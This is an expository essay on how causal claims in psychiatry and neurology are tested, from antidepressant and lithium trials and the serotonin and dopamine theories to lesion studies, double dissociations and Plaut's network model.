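If scores follow a bell curve, a patient picked at random from the drug group will do better than one picked from the placebo group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the drug were no better than placebo.

Nobody seriously disputes that this average difference exists, but people disagree about whether it matters. It is roughly two points on the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 52, and the British body that writes treatment guidelines once used three points as its threshold for a worthwhile effect. Critics such as the psychologist Irving Kirsch add that side effects let some patients guess that they are on the real drug, which may exaggerate the benefit. Cipriani and colleagues called the effects mostly modest. They found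 larger effects in older and smaller trials, a possible sign of bias, and rated only 18 percent of the trials as at low risk of bias. Some patients could still benefit greatly even if the average effect is small.

In *Response to acute monotherapy for major depressive disorder* (2022), Stone and colleagues, including Kirsch, analyzed individual patient records from 232 trials submitted to the US drug regulator. The average difference between drug and placebo was again small, at 1.75 points, but 24.5 percent of patients on a drug had a large response, compared with 9.6 percent on placebo. It is probably true both that most patients would hardly notice the difference and that some benefit a great deal.

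The most important evidence for lithium concerns relapse. By 1954 Schou had tested the drug against placebo in acute mania, assigning some patients by coin toss. In 1967 he and Poul Baastrup reported that patients had relapsed every eight months on average before taking lithium, but only every 60 to 85 months while taking it. Critics at London's Maudsley Hospital objected that the study had no control group. People tend to start treatment when their illness is at its worst, so they may well improve afterwards whatever they take. Fountoulakis thinks the critics were probably right about the method, although they were wrong to doubt that lithium worked.

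Baastrup and Schou answered with a double-blind trial in 1970. They took 84 patients who were already on lithium and secretly switched 39 of them to placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 had relapsed, while none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. But stopping lithium suddenly can bring on mania, so the trial may have exaggerated how well the drug prevents relapse. Researchers still use this design. *Antidepressants for the treatment of adults with major depressive disorder* (Kishi, Ikuta and colleagues, 2022) included only trials that stabilised patients on the drug before randomising them.

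Later figures for bipolar disorder are less dramatic. *Lithium prescription patterns for bipolar disorder at a psychiatric hospital in KwaZulu-Natal* cites a review of 15 randomised trials in which 61 percent of patients on placebo and 39 percent on mood-stabilising drugs had a recurrence within 1.9 years. In BALANCE, a trial comparing lithium with the epilepsy drug valproate, 41 percent of patients on lithium and 31 percent on valproate stayed free of episodes.

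### What a randomised trial establishes

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug. Apart from bad luck, nothing that affects a patient's recovery can also affect which group the patient is in, and a convincing placebo keeps expectations the same in both groups. The trial therefore comes close to meeting two of Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention. It estimates

average effect = average outcome if everyone took the drug − average outcome if nobody did.

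In the 15 trials of mood stabilisers, this was 39 − 61 = −22, or 22 fewer recurrences for every 100 patients. It does not follow that the drugs helped exactly 22 patients in every 100, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug over the same period. These two imaginary groups of 100 patients would produce identical trial results:

| What would happen to the patient | Group A | Group B |
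|---|---|---|
| Recurrence only without the drug | 22 | 61 |
| Recurrence only with the drug | 0 | 39 |
| Recurrence either way | 39 | 0 |
| No recurrence either way | 39 | 0 |

In group A the drug helps 22 people and harms nobody, while in group B it helps 61 and harms 39. Group B is not very plausible, but we would need other evidence to exclude it. The same caution applies to the extra 15 percent of patients who had a large response to antidepressants.

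A trial gives even less information about how lithium leads to recovery. The difference between the groups combines everything lithium does in the body. That difference could be the same whichever enzyme lithium worked through, just as raising X had the same effect on Z in both systems of equations, and a larger trial would only estimate it more precisely. To find out how lithium works, researchers have to intervene on the enzymes.

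### Rival explanations of lithium

Researchers have been trying to explain how lithium works for decades. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, observes that each generation has found lithium acting on whatever it was studying at the time. In the 1960s this was the brain's use of noradrenaline, followed by receptors, signalling inside cells, genes, and the survival of neurons. Lithium may act on all of these, since it is a simple ion that works at far higher concentrations than most drugs, but that makes it very hard to find out which effect helps the patient.

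The most influential account concerns inositol, a substance that cells need for relaying signals. An enzyme recycles inositol, and lithium blocks the enzyme, but only after the enzyme has picked up the molecule it works on. If S is the amount of that molecule and L is the concentration of lithium, the enzyme works at the rate

v = V·S / (K + S(1 + L/0.8)).

V and K are constants, and 0.8 is about the concentration of lithium in a treated patient's blood, in millimoles per litre. At that level, lithium slows the enzyme by 48 percent in a cell where S is ten times K, but by only 8 percent in a cell where S is a tenth of K. Lithium would thus affect overactive neurons, which use a lot of inositol, much more than quiet ones. This is an elegant explanation of how such a crude drug could calm mania, and other drugs give it some support. *Inositol Phosphates and Synthesizing Enzymes* points out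 that valproate and carbamazepine, which also treat bipolar disorder but have quite different structures, lower inositol too, valproate through a different enzyme.

If the account is right, another drug that blocks the enzyme should act like lithium. Ebselen blocks it and lowers inositol in the brain, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory found that it did not reproduce lithium's effects in important behavioural tests on animals. Another group had earlier reported that ebselen had lithium-like effects in mice, and Belmaker's own laboratory had found that mice without the gene for the enzyme behaved like mice given lithium. Belmaker thinks the ebselen result undermines decades of work. It is a serious problem for the account, but rodent behaviour is a poor substitute for mania, which weakens the evidence on both sides.

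A second account concerns GSK-3, an enzyme that helps to regulate metabolism and gene activity. Lithium inhibits it directly, but at around 2.1 millimoles per litre, well above the usual level in patients. Belmaker therefore asks whether this inhibition explains lithium's benefits or its toxicity. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens*, a review from July 2026, presents GSK-3 inhibition as one of lithium's key mechanisms. It says lithium may also inhibit the enzyme indirectly, by promoting a chemical change that switches it off. Belmaker's point about concentration applies less to this route. A selective GSK-3 inhibitor that reached the brain would allow a proper test in patients, but nobody has developed one suitable for trials as an alternative to lithium.

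Belmaker's laboratory also studied cyclic AMP, another signalling molecule, and found that lithium blocked its normal response to adrenaline in patients. But lithium's effect on the proteins involved depended heavily on how much magnesium was in the test tube, and the research did not lead to a new drug.

Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, add effects on the immune system, biological rhythms and mitochondria to the list of possible mechanisms and conclude that researchers have not fully worked out how lithium helps. *Lithium Therapeutic Functions* (February 2026) reaches the same conclusion. There may not be a single answer, because bipolar disorder may be several illnesses that lithium relieves in different ways.

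### Treating patients without an explanation

Doctors nevertheless became much better at using lithium. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950, and Cade gave up the drug. Around the same time, Edward Trautner and Charles Noack in Melbourne began measuring the lithium in patients' blood and adjusting the dose. They treated 100 people without a death. Doctors later learned to monitor the kidneys and thyroid as well. They made these improvements by carefully measuring doses and outcomes, without needing to know what lithium does in the brain.

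Cade tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium, hoping to find a less toxic substitute for lithium, but none worked. Because he didn't know which of lithium's effects mattered, he could not tell what a substitute needed to do. Belmaker says that researchers still lack a rational way to design an improved version.

They also cannot predict who will respond. A genetic study of 2,563 patients at 22 sites found a single region of the genome associated with response to lithium, and Belmaker doubts that it accounts for much of the variation. The best predictor so far is the patient's history. People who recover completely between episodes and have few other psychiatric problems tend to do well on lithium, but they might do well on any treatment. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients with and without this history to lithium or another drug, and see whether lithium's advantage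 was larger in the first group. Belmaker knows of no real test of this. For now, psychiatrists mostly find out whether lithium suits a patient by prescribing it and waiting. If the patient used to relapse every eight months or so, it can take more than a year to be reasonably sure.

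## How theories inferred from drug effects were tested

Psychiatrists could prescribe lithium without an explanation, but researchers still wanted one, and they often tried to infer it from the effects of drugs. If a drug that raises the level of some brain chemical relieves depression, perhaps depressed people have too little of that chemical. This kind of inference from treatment, called *ex juvantibus* reasoning, led Cade to wonder about a lack of lithium. The standard objection is that aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

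Put like that, the mistake looks too silly for anyone to make. A more careful version starts from what the drug does in the body. Aspirin lowers prostaglandins, so perhaps people with headaches have too many of them. That could be true, but the relief doesn't show it. Suppose the severity of a symptom is the sum of two signals, a + b, and a drug lowers a by 2:

| | a | b | Severity without the drug | Severity on the drug |
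|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient with raised a | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Patient with raised b | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The drug brings both patients back to the healthy level of 3, although one of them had a perfectly normal a all along.

If a researcher compared many drugs, those that lower a more would give more relief in both patients. This is good evidence that the drugs work by lowering a, but it doesn't show why anyone is ill. The researcher could also raise a by 2 in a healthy person. The severity would rise to 5, which shows that a raised a can produce the symptom but not that it did so in a given patient. The researcher can tell the two patients apart only by measuring a in them. They should be untreated when this is done, because the drug itself changes a. Even then, a real abnormality may be a result of the illness and not its cause.

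### Depression and the monoamines

Monoamines are chemical messengers that include noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine. A nerve cell releases them into the narrow gap between itself and the next cell, where they act on receptors. Transporter proteins then pump them back into the first cell, and an enzyme called monoamine oxidase breaks some of them down.

By the early 1960s pharmacologists knew that iproniazid, the tuberculosis drug that had improved patients' moods, blocks this enzyme. Imipramine blocks the pump that removes noradrenaline. Both drugs therefore leave more of the messenger in the gap. Reserpine, a drug for high blood pressure, has roughly the opposite effect because it empties the cells' stores of monoamines, and some patients who took it became depressed.

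In 1965 the American psychiatrist Joseph Schildkraut combined these observations in *The Catecholamine Hypothesis of Affective Disorders*. He proposed that some depressions, and perhaps all, involve a shortage of noradrenaline at important receptors in the brain, and that mania may involve an excess. He cautioned that the idea was "at best, a reductionistic oversimplification". The reserpine evidence was weaker than it looked, because ten years earlier two London psychiatrists had tested reserpine against placebo in anxious and depressed patients and found that it helped them.

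Other researchers, including the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen in 1967, argued that serotonin mattered more. Their version became famous after Prozac went on sale in the late 1980s. Prozac, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), blocks the serotonin pump and has much less effect on the other pumps. *The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys suggesting that at least 80 percent of the public now think it is established that a "chemical imbalance" causes depression.

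SSRIs block the reuptake of serotonin within hours of the first dose, but patients usually need weeks to recover. If a shortage of serotonin were all that was wrong, correcting it should work faster. Defenders of the serotonin theory pointed out that the cells that release serotonin have receptors that sense it and slow the release. At first these receptors offset part of the drug's effect, and they take two or three weeks to become less sensitive. Later analyses of trials also found that some of the improvement comes in the first two weeks. The delay therefore counts against the simplest form of the theory, but not against every form.

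French doctors began prescribing the antidepressant tianeptine in the late 1980s. In rats it appeared to speed up the removal of serotonin, the opposite of what an SSRI does, yet in trials it relieved depression about as well as SSRIs did. For years critics used it as a clear counterexample to the theory that low serotonin causes depression. But later experiments found little change in the serotonin outside cells, and in 2014 researchers discovered that tianeptine activates an opioid receptor. Tianeptine probably doesn't relieve depression by lowering serotonin, but it does show that a drug can relieve depression without blocking the pump that removes serotonin.

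Brain scans show that the lowest effective doses of several SSRIs all block about 80 percent of the serotonin pumps, which suggests that these drugs work by blocking the pumps. But this pattern doesn't hold for all antidepressants. Bupropion, one of the 21 drugs that did better than placebo in Cipriani and colleagues' analysis, has hardly any effect on serotonin.

### Lowering serotonin on purpose

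If low serotonin causes depression, lowering it should make people depressed. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. In a tryptophan depletion study, volunteers drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, which is thought to lower the brain's serotonin within five to seven hours. As a control, the same volunteers on another day, or a separate group, drink a balanced mixture that includes tryptophan.

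A 2007 meta-analysis by Ruhé, Mason and Schene combined these experiments. The figures below, which Moncrieff and colleagues reproduce, give the effect on mood in standard deviations for studies in which the same people took both drinks:

| Participants | Effect on mood | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no family history of depression | −0.19 | −0.43 to 0.05 |
| Healthy, with a family history | −0.56 | −1.00 to −0.13 |
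| Recovered from depression, on antidepressants | −0.49 | −0.89 to −0.10 |
| Recovered from depression, off antidepressants | −1.90 | −3.02 to −0.78 |

A brief fall in serotonin isn't enough to cause depression, since most healthy people hardly notice it. But it can make people who have recovered from a depression markedly low again. In Woodward's terms, the effect depends on the background conditions. These studies are small, though. The family-history result, for example, comes from 75 people, and one later study looked for it and didn't find it.

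The drink may also be a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning that it changes more than its target. Moncrieff and colleagues list other possible effects, including changes to the brain's blood vessels and amino acid balance, any of which could affect mood without involving serotonin.

Perhaps the most revealing depletion experiments compared patients who had recovered on different drugs. Pedro Delgado and his colleagues found that the serotonin-depleting drink often brought depression back in patients taking an SSRI, but rarely in those taking desipramine, which acts mainly on noradrenaline. This is strong evidence that SSRIs work through serotonin. It also counts against the idea that every recovered patient depends on serotonin in the same way, since most desipramine patients stayed well when their serotonin fell.

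### The umbrella review and its critics

Moncrieff and colleagues wrote an umbrella review, a review of existing reviews, and included a few very large studies. The review covered 17 publications in six areas: serotonin and its breakdown product in body fluids, one type of serotonin receptor, the serotonin pump, tryptophan depletion, the gene for the pump, and the interaction of that gene with stress.

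Two overlapping meta-analyses, the larger with about 1,000 people, found no difference between depressed and healthy people in spinal fluid levels of serotonin's breakdown product. In a study of women past the menopause, those taking antidepressants had less serotonin in their blood, whether or not they were depressed. The clearest results came from genetic studies. Earlier, mostly smaller studies had linked depression to a short variant of the gene for the serotonin pump, but in a sample of 115,257 people, the odds of depression were the same with either variant, to three decimal places. Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that the serotonin theory "is not empirically substantiated".

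The review was very widely reported and drew sharp replies. Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, accused it of selective reporting and of grading the evidence with criteria devised for the review. Another reply, *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, objected that the review mixed different kinds of study and did not make clear how it had chosen individual studies.

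The best of these criticisms concerns depletion. Moncrieff and colleagues write that mood fell "slightly" more after depletion than after the sham drink in people diagnosed with depression, and that most of them had taken or were taking antidepressants. But their own table contains the figure of −1.90 for recovered patients who were off the drugs, which is large. Jauhar and colleagues concede that several of the studies behind this figure came from one group, and that leaving out a possible outlier reduces it to −1.06. That would still be a large effect. They also cite a meta-analysis, which the review left out, showing that depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood, by 0.84 standard deviations in those not taking medication. But depressed people often eat badly, so low tryptophan could be a result of the illness.

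Brain scans measure the serotonin system more directly, but counting serotonin pumps doesn't show whether serotonin is low. Several meta-analyses found fewer pumps in some parts of depressed people's brains. Moncrieff and colleagues reasoned that fewer pumps would leave more serotonin in the gap, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Jauhar and colleagues replied that there may be fewer pumps because there are fewer serotonin cells, or because the cells make fewer pumps, and in that case serotonin could be low.

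Some newer studies use brain scans to test the question more directly. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer and measure where it collects. Erritzoe and colleagues (2023) used a tracer that attaches to serotonin receptors, then gave volunteers amphetamine, which makes cells release serotonin. The released serotonin pushes some of the tracer off the receptors, so the signal drops less when cells release less serotonin. The drop was smaller in 17 people with depression, none of them on antidepressants, than in healthy people. An earlier PET study suggested that unmedicated patients also make less serotonin. These studies are the best direct evidence that something about serotonin differs in depression, and Jauhar and colleagues are right that it would be premature to stop looking. But 17 patients is a very small sample, and the result concerns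 how much serotonin cells release when a drug forces them to.

Defenders of the serotonin theory still cite the effects of treatment as evidence. Jauhar and colleagues end by saying that the proven efficacy of SSRIs "lends credibility" to their view. *The self on its axis* (2022) calls the response to these drugs "perhaps the best evidence" that serotonin is involved in depression. If it is the best evidence, the case is not strong, because the drugs might help in other ways. Moncrieff and colleagues mention, for example, that they might dull emotions in general, which would work equally well in someone whose serotonin had always been normal.

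The depletion studies support the claim that low serotonin can bring depression back in some vulnerable people, but direct measurement gives little support to the popular theory that depressed people in general have too little serotonin.

### Schizophrenia and dopamine

The dopamine theory of schizophrenia started in much the same way, but its supporters had better evidence. In 1963 the Swedish pharmacologists Arvid Carlsson and Margit Lindqvist gave mice chlorpromazine or haloperidol, another antipsychotic, and found more of the breakdown products of dopamine and noradrenaline in their brains. They suggested that the drugs block monoamine receptors and that cells respond by releasing more dopamine and noradrenaline.

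It was unclear which monoamine mattered. *Philip Seeman's contributions to the story of schizophrenia* (Seeman, 2022), by the psychiatrist Mary Seeman about her late husband, gives the reasons for suspecting dopamine. Patients on antipsychotic drugs often developed the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, which researchers had recently linked to a lack of dopamine. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine, was known to cause psychotic symptoms. In 1966 the Dutch pharmacologist Jacques van Rossum wrote that, if the drugs did turn out to block dopamine, "overstimulation of dopamine receptors could then be part of the aetiology", meaning the cause of the illness. This is a clear example of inferring an illness's cause from its treatment, although van Rossum presented the conclusion only as a possibility.

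Philip Seeman, in Toronto, set out to find the receptor. He calculated that haloperidol works in the brain at only about one nanomole per litre, so he needed an extremely radioactive version to see where it went. Getting one took years. He then mixed it with brain tissue, washed the tissue and found that some of the drug had stuck. To check that it had stuck to something relevant, he tested two mirror-image forms of another drug, only one of which is active. The active form blocked the site much better. Of the four natural messengers he tried, dopamine bound to the site most strongly. Researchers now call this site the D2 receptor.

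In 1976 Seeman's group plotted the usual daily dose of each antipsychotic against the concentration needed to displace the labelled haloperidol. The points fell close to a straight line for doses from about one milligram to several hundred. Ian Creese, David Burt and Solomon Snyder at Johns Hopkins University published the same relation that year.

A little arithmetic shows why this was impressive. If C is the concentration of a drug in the brain and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors, the fraction it occupies is

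f = C / (C + K), which gives C = K · f / (1 − f).

*Potential Mechanisms for Why Not All Antipsychotics Are Able to Occupy Dopamine* puts the occupancy needed for a clinical effect at 60 to 75 percent for drugs that only block the receptor. The drug's concentration, C, must then be between 1.5 and 3 times K, the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. A drug that binds a hundred times less tightly needs a concentration a hundred times higher, so if the drugs reach the brain about equally well, effective doses should rise in proportion to K. They do rise this way with K for D2 receptors, but not with K for D1, another dopamine receptor. This pattern would be a strange coincidence if the drugs didn't work by blocking D2 receptors.

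The graph doesn't show what is wrong with the patients. Pharmacologists could draw a similar one for aspirin and related drugs, but nobody would conclude from it that a faulty enzyme causes headaches. The antipsychotic graph also doesn't show that blocking D2 receptors is the only way to treat psychosis. By the 1970s drug companies were choosing new antipsychotics partly by whether they counteracted dopamine-like drugs in animals, so a drug that worked in some other way would probably never have appeared on the graph. Clozapine was an early hint that there were other ways to treat psychosis. Żuraw, Urbański and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond dopamine*, point out that it occupies relatively few D2 receptors yet works better than other drugs for patients who haven't responded to them.

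The effects of the opposite chemical change support the dopamine theory of schizophrenia better than the serotonin theory of depression. *Beyond antipsychotics* notes that drugs that increase dopamine, such as amphetamine, can cause psychotic symptoms in healthy people and worsen them in people with schizophrenia. Lowering serotonin has no comparable effect on most healthy people. But amphetamine mainly produces suspicion, delusions and hallucinations, not the withdrawal and lack of motivation that also mark schizophrenia. Phencyclidine and ketamine, which block a receptor for a different messenger, glutamate, can also produce psychotic symptoms, so these symptoms evidently have more than one possible cause.

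### What the scans found

PET scans let researchers look for the supposed excess of dopamine in living people. The brain makes dopamine from L-dopa, so researchers inject a radioactive form of L-dopa and measure how fast cells in the striatum, a dopamine-rich region deep in the brain, take it up and convert it to dopamine.

A 2019 review, *Schizophrenia, Dopamine and the Striatum*, reported that people with psychosis make and release more dopamine in the striatum than healthy people, and called the increase robust. But a 2025 meta-analysis by Zhao, Li and colleagues, *Resolving the heterogeneity of dopamine subsystems dysfunction in schizophrenia*, found that patients as a whole did not differ reliably from healthy people in how much dopamine they made. Patients who were off medication when scanned made 0.38 standard deviations more than healthy people, and those who had never taken antipsychotics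 made 0.74 more. Patients on medication showed no difference.

We would expect this pattern if the excess is part of the illness and treatment hides it, and it shows why researchers should measure untreated people. However, the result for people who had never taken antipsychotics comes from only 45 patients, and their measurements overlap a lot with those of healthy people. If the measurements follow bell curves, a difference of 0.74 means a randomly chosen patient makes more dopamine than a randomly chosen healthy person about 70 percent of the time.

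It is less clear whether the receptors are abnormal. The 2019 review found no major change in D2 receptors and their close relatives. Zhao and colleagues found more of them in the striatum of unmedicated patients, but the increase was clear only in early studies with one tracer, and studies with two other tracers did not show it. Reported increases have also shrunk over the years. It is safer to conclude that the receptors are roughly normal and that the cells supplying them with dopamine are overactive in many patients.

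If so, antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, where little is wrong, while the main fault is in the neurons that release too much dopamine. The drugs led researchers to the right chemical, which the aspirin argument would not lead anyone to expect, but reasoning from the drugs alone would have placed the fault in the receptors.

Excess dopamine also doesn't explain every patient's illness. *Dopamine Dynamics and Neurobiology of Non-Response to Antipsychotics* describes a PET study in which patients who responded to antipsychotics made more dopamine in parts of the striatum than those who did not. Żuraw and colleagues report that about 30 percent of patients benefit too little from the drugs. Some of these patients may have a form of schizophrenia that is not caused by a problem with dopamine.

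### Xanomeline-trospium

In September 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Cobenfy, the first antipsychotic for schizophrenia that does not act directly on dopamine receptors. Cobenfy contains xanomeline, which activates muscarinic receptors, mainly types M1 and M4. These receptors respond to the messenger acetylcholine. When researchers tested xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease in the 1990s, they noticed that it reduced hallucinations and suspicion but made many patients sick. Cobenfy also contains trospium, which hardly enters the brain and blocks muscarinic receptors in the rest of the body.

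In three five-week placebo-controlled trials, patients' symptom scores fell by 8.4 to 11.6 points more on the drug than on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. Żuraw and colleagues convert these differences to between 0.60 and 0.75 standard deviations. The patients did not gain weight or develop the stiffness and tremor that D2 blockers cause.

Żuraw and colleagues warn against inferring from the effects of treatment that schizophrenia is a shortage of acetylcholine. *Xanomeline-trospium* cites a study that found fewer M1 receptors in the brains of some patients with schizophrenia. This is some direct evidence for a muscarinic deficit, but it apparently applies only to a subgroup.

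The drug does not refute the dopamine theory either, because it may lower dopamine indirectly. Activating M4 receptors is usually thought to reduce dopamine release in the striatum. Correll (2026), in *Muscarinic Treatment for Schizophrenia*, calls this a presynaptic answer to a presynaptic problem, meaning that the drug acts on the sending end of the synapse, where the scans found the excess. That would make it a better match for the illness than the older drugs.

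The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In rats, xanomeline reduced the activity of the dopamine cells that project to the areas thought to be involved in psychosis. But when other researchers measured dopamine directly in one of those areas, the nucleus accumbens, xanomeline had increased it. Żuraw and colleagues report both results and do not reconcile them. A more selective drug, emraclidine, should have been a good test. It acts on M4 alone, so it should have worked if M4 were enough, but according to BioWorld it failed in two phase II trials in November 2024. Patients on placebo also improved a good deal in those trials, which makes a real effect harder to detect, so these results aren't decisive either.

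Xanomeline-trospium's later record is uneven. In the ARISE trial, patients whose symptoms had persisted on another antipsychotic added either xanomeline-trospium or a placebo. *Cobenfy as Add-On Treatment for Schizophrenia Fails to Meet Primary Endpoint* (Kuntz, 2025) reports that after six weeks the xanomeline-trospium group had improved by only 2.0 points more than the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.11). We would expect this if the new drug and the old ones both work by weakening the same dopamine signal, because a second drug would then have less to add. But add-on trials in schizophrenia often fail for other reasons. ConsultantLive reports a larger benefit, 3.4 points, among patients whose other drug was not risperidone. The company made that comparison after seeing the results, so a new trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

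The most recent data concern psychosis in Alzheimer's disease. *Clinical Data From Phase 3 ADEPT Studies Evaluating KarXT for Alzheimer Disease* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that patients' scores for hallucinations and delusions fell by 12.0 points from an average of 14.4 over 12 weeks on KarXT. The fall is large, but this part of the study had no placebo group, and patients knew they were taking the drug. As of November 2026, the results of the placebo-controlled parts were still blinded.

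### Parkinson's disease

Levodopa (L-dopa), the main treatment for Parkinson's disease, is the raw material from which the brain makes dopamine. In 1957 Carlsson and his colleagues gave animals reserpine, which left them almost motionless, and then levodopa, which quickly restored their movement. The raw material for serotonin did not have this effect. Carlsson's group soon showed that much of the brain's dopamine is in the striatum, which helps to control movement.

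Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz in Vienna then measured dopamine in the brains of people who had died. In 1960 they reported that all six people with Parkinson's disease had lost most of the dopamine in the striatum, while two people with Huntington's disease, which also disturbs movement, had not. After these measurements, Hornykiewicz persuaded the neurologist Walther Birkmayer to inject patients with levodopa. In 1961 Birkmayer and Hornykiewicz reported that people who had been unable to sit up or stand could do so for a few hours at a time. In 1967 George Cotzias in New York showed that large oral doses, increased slowly, could keep patients moving.

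The researchers had already measured the dopamine deficit, so they did not have to infer it from the treatment's effect. The treatment tested the prediction that patients would improve. If they had not improved, the missing dopamine might have been a harmless by-product of the disease.

The other tests also support the dopamine theory. Patients with more severe slowness and stiffness have generally lost more dopamine. Reducing dopamine's action also produces the condition, as doctors learned from chlorpromazine. They saw this again in California in 1982, when several young people became rigid and almost immobile after injecting a badly made synthetic opioid. It contained MPTP, a chemical that destroys the cells that supply the striatum with dopamine, and levodopa helped these patients too.

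The measurement in the striatum was the strongest of this evidence because it showed that dopamine was missing in the patients themselves. It showed less about how the illness begins, because the brain compensates so well that symptoms usually appear only after the disease has been under way for years and most of the dopamine in the striatum is gone. Levodopa replaces the dopamine but does not stop the cells from dying, and it does much less for the dementia that many patients develop. Its success cannot show why the cells die, which is still largely unknown.

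## Lesion studies of the brain

Parkinson's disease kills a particular group of brain cells, and patients lose the ability to move freely. Neurologists have learned much about the brain from losses like this, especially those caused by lesions, which are areas of tissue that a stroke, an injury or surgery has destroyed. If a patient loses an ability when an area is destroyed, a natural inference is that the ability depended on that area. This is a localisation claim, and the best-known one concerns speech.

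### Broca's patient

Louis Victor Leborgne had lived in the Bicêtre hospital near Paris for 21 years when the surgeon Paul Broca began treating him for a badly infected leg in April 1861. Whatever anyone asked him, he said "tan, tan", though he could swear when he lost his temper. He seemed to understand most of what people said to him, and he answered questions about numbers by holding up his fingers. He died within a week, and Broca examined his brain and found a lot of damage on the left side, worst in the lower part of the frontal lobe.

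Broca used Leborgne's history to infer which part of the damaged area mattered for speech. Leborgne had lost his speech about ten years before his right arm weakened. Broca supposed that the damage had started where it was worst and spread outwards, so he attributed the loss of speech, the earlier symptom, to that place. Later that year he examined a second patient, Lelong, who had been able to say only a handful of words, and found a smaller lesion in nearly the same place.

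Lesion evidence has an advantage over brain scans, which pick out areas that are active during a task whether or not the task needs them. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) points out that lesions can identify regions that an ability requires. But a lesion rarely matches one region. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and her colleagues scanned the two preserved brains with MRI. Broca had kept them whole and so had seen only the surface, but the damage went much deeper, into long bundles of fibres that connect the front of the brain to the back. Neurologists have also found that people with a stroke confined to Broca's area usually regain their speech within weeks or months. Broca had found a place where damage affects speech, but a loss as lasting as Leborgne's seems to require damage beyond that area.

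Studying more patients helps less than one might expect. Bell and Bultitude explain in *Methods matter* (2018) that strokes follow the brain's arteries, so they damage some regions often and others hardly ever, and the damage does not follow the boundaries that interest researchers. If two neighbouring areas are nearly always destroyed together, hundreds of patients may not show which of them mattered. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested this with simulated lesions, where the right answer was known. Even when only one region contributed to an ability, methods that examined each region separately attributed substantial contributions to several. Methods that considered all the regions together did much better.

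### Single and double dissociations

Leborgne could understand speech but could not speak. When damage removes one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a dissociation. It suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, but the lost ability might just be more demanding. Suppose tasks A and B both draw on one general resource, r, which is 1 in a healthy person. Task A needs r to be at least 0.3, and task B needs it to be at least 0.6. Damage that lowers r to 0.5 will abolish B and leave A intact, even though neither task has its own part of the brain.

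No amount of damage to r could abolish A while sparing B. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore urged researchers to look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient, with damage elsewhere, has lost A but kept B.

Tim Shallice made the requirement more exact in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Most patients can still do a task, but less well than before. Researchers therefore have to compare the patients with each other on each task. It is not enough that one patient does better on A than on B and the other shows the reverse. If scores on both tasks can only rise with the amount of a single resource, the patient with more of it must do at least as well on both. So if the first patient beats the second on A, and the second beats the first on B, a single resource cannot explain the results, provided that the two were alike before they were injured.

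Some people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows damage to the left hemisphere, can read most concrete words, such as "chair", but few abstract ones, such as "idea". In 1981 Elizabeth Warrington described a patient with the opposite pattern, C.A.V., who read 55 percent of abstract words and only 36 percent of concrete ones. The two patterns can't both be explained by abstract words being harder. They suggest, but do not prove, that the brain has one module, or self-contained part, for concrete words and another for abstract words.

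Shallice warned against inferring modules from double dissociations. If the brain has modules, damage to them will produce double dissociations, but damage to other kinds of system might produce them too.

### Plaut's network

David Plaut described such a system in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He and Shallice had trained a small artificial neural network to go from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings, and from there to their pronunciation. Half the words were concrete and half were abstract. The network represented each meaning as a set of features. Concrete words had about 18 features on average and abstract words about five, because we can say more about what a chair is like than an idea.

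A direct pathway converted a word's spelling into a rough version of its meaning. A second group of units, the clean-up units, then moved this rough version towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Every word used both the pathway and the clean-up units. When Plaut damaged the direct pathway, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones, because the many features of a concrete word gave the clean-up units enough information to recover its meaning. When he severely damaged the clean-up units, the network read abstract words better, because concrete words had come to depend more on clean-up.

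The network therefore showed both patients' patterns even though it had no module for either type of word. The double dissociation still correctly implied that more than one thing could go wrong, and the two kinds of damage did affect parts with different jobs. But those jobs were getting a rough meaning and cleaning it up, which nobody would have guessed from the words that the damaged network misread.

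Plaut also made many lesions of the same size in the same part of the network and found that their effects varied a good deal by chance. Neuropsychologists tend to publish the most striking cases, so some published dissociations may be extreme examples of this kind of chance variation.

### Gregory's radio

In a 1961 essay, "The brain as an engineering problem", the psychologist Richard Gregory worried about the names we give to parts. He pointed out that removing any of several resistors from a radio can make it howl, but an engineer would not conclude that these resistors are howl suppressors. Physiologists who saw new activity after brain damage had proposed "suppressor regions" on much the same grounds.

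A little algebra shows what can happen in the radio. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by G, and a fraction f of the output leaks back into the input. Then

output = G × input / (1 − Gf).

If the gain G is 50 and f is 0.01, the output is 100 times the input and the radio works. If removing a resistor raises G to 100, Gf reaches 1, the formula breaks down, and the leaking signal sustains itself as a howl. The resistor set the gain, but the howl comes from the whole loop, including the leak, which may be nowhere near the resistor. To work out what the resistor does, we need to know how the circuit works, which is what we ran the experiment to find out.

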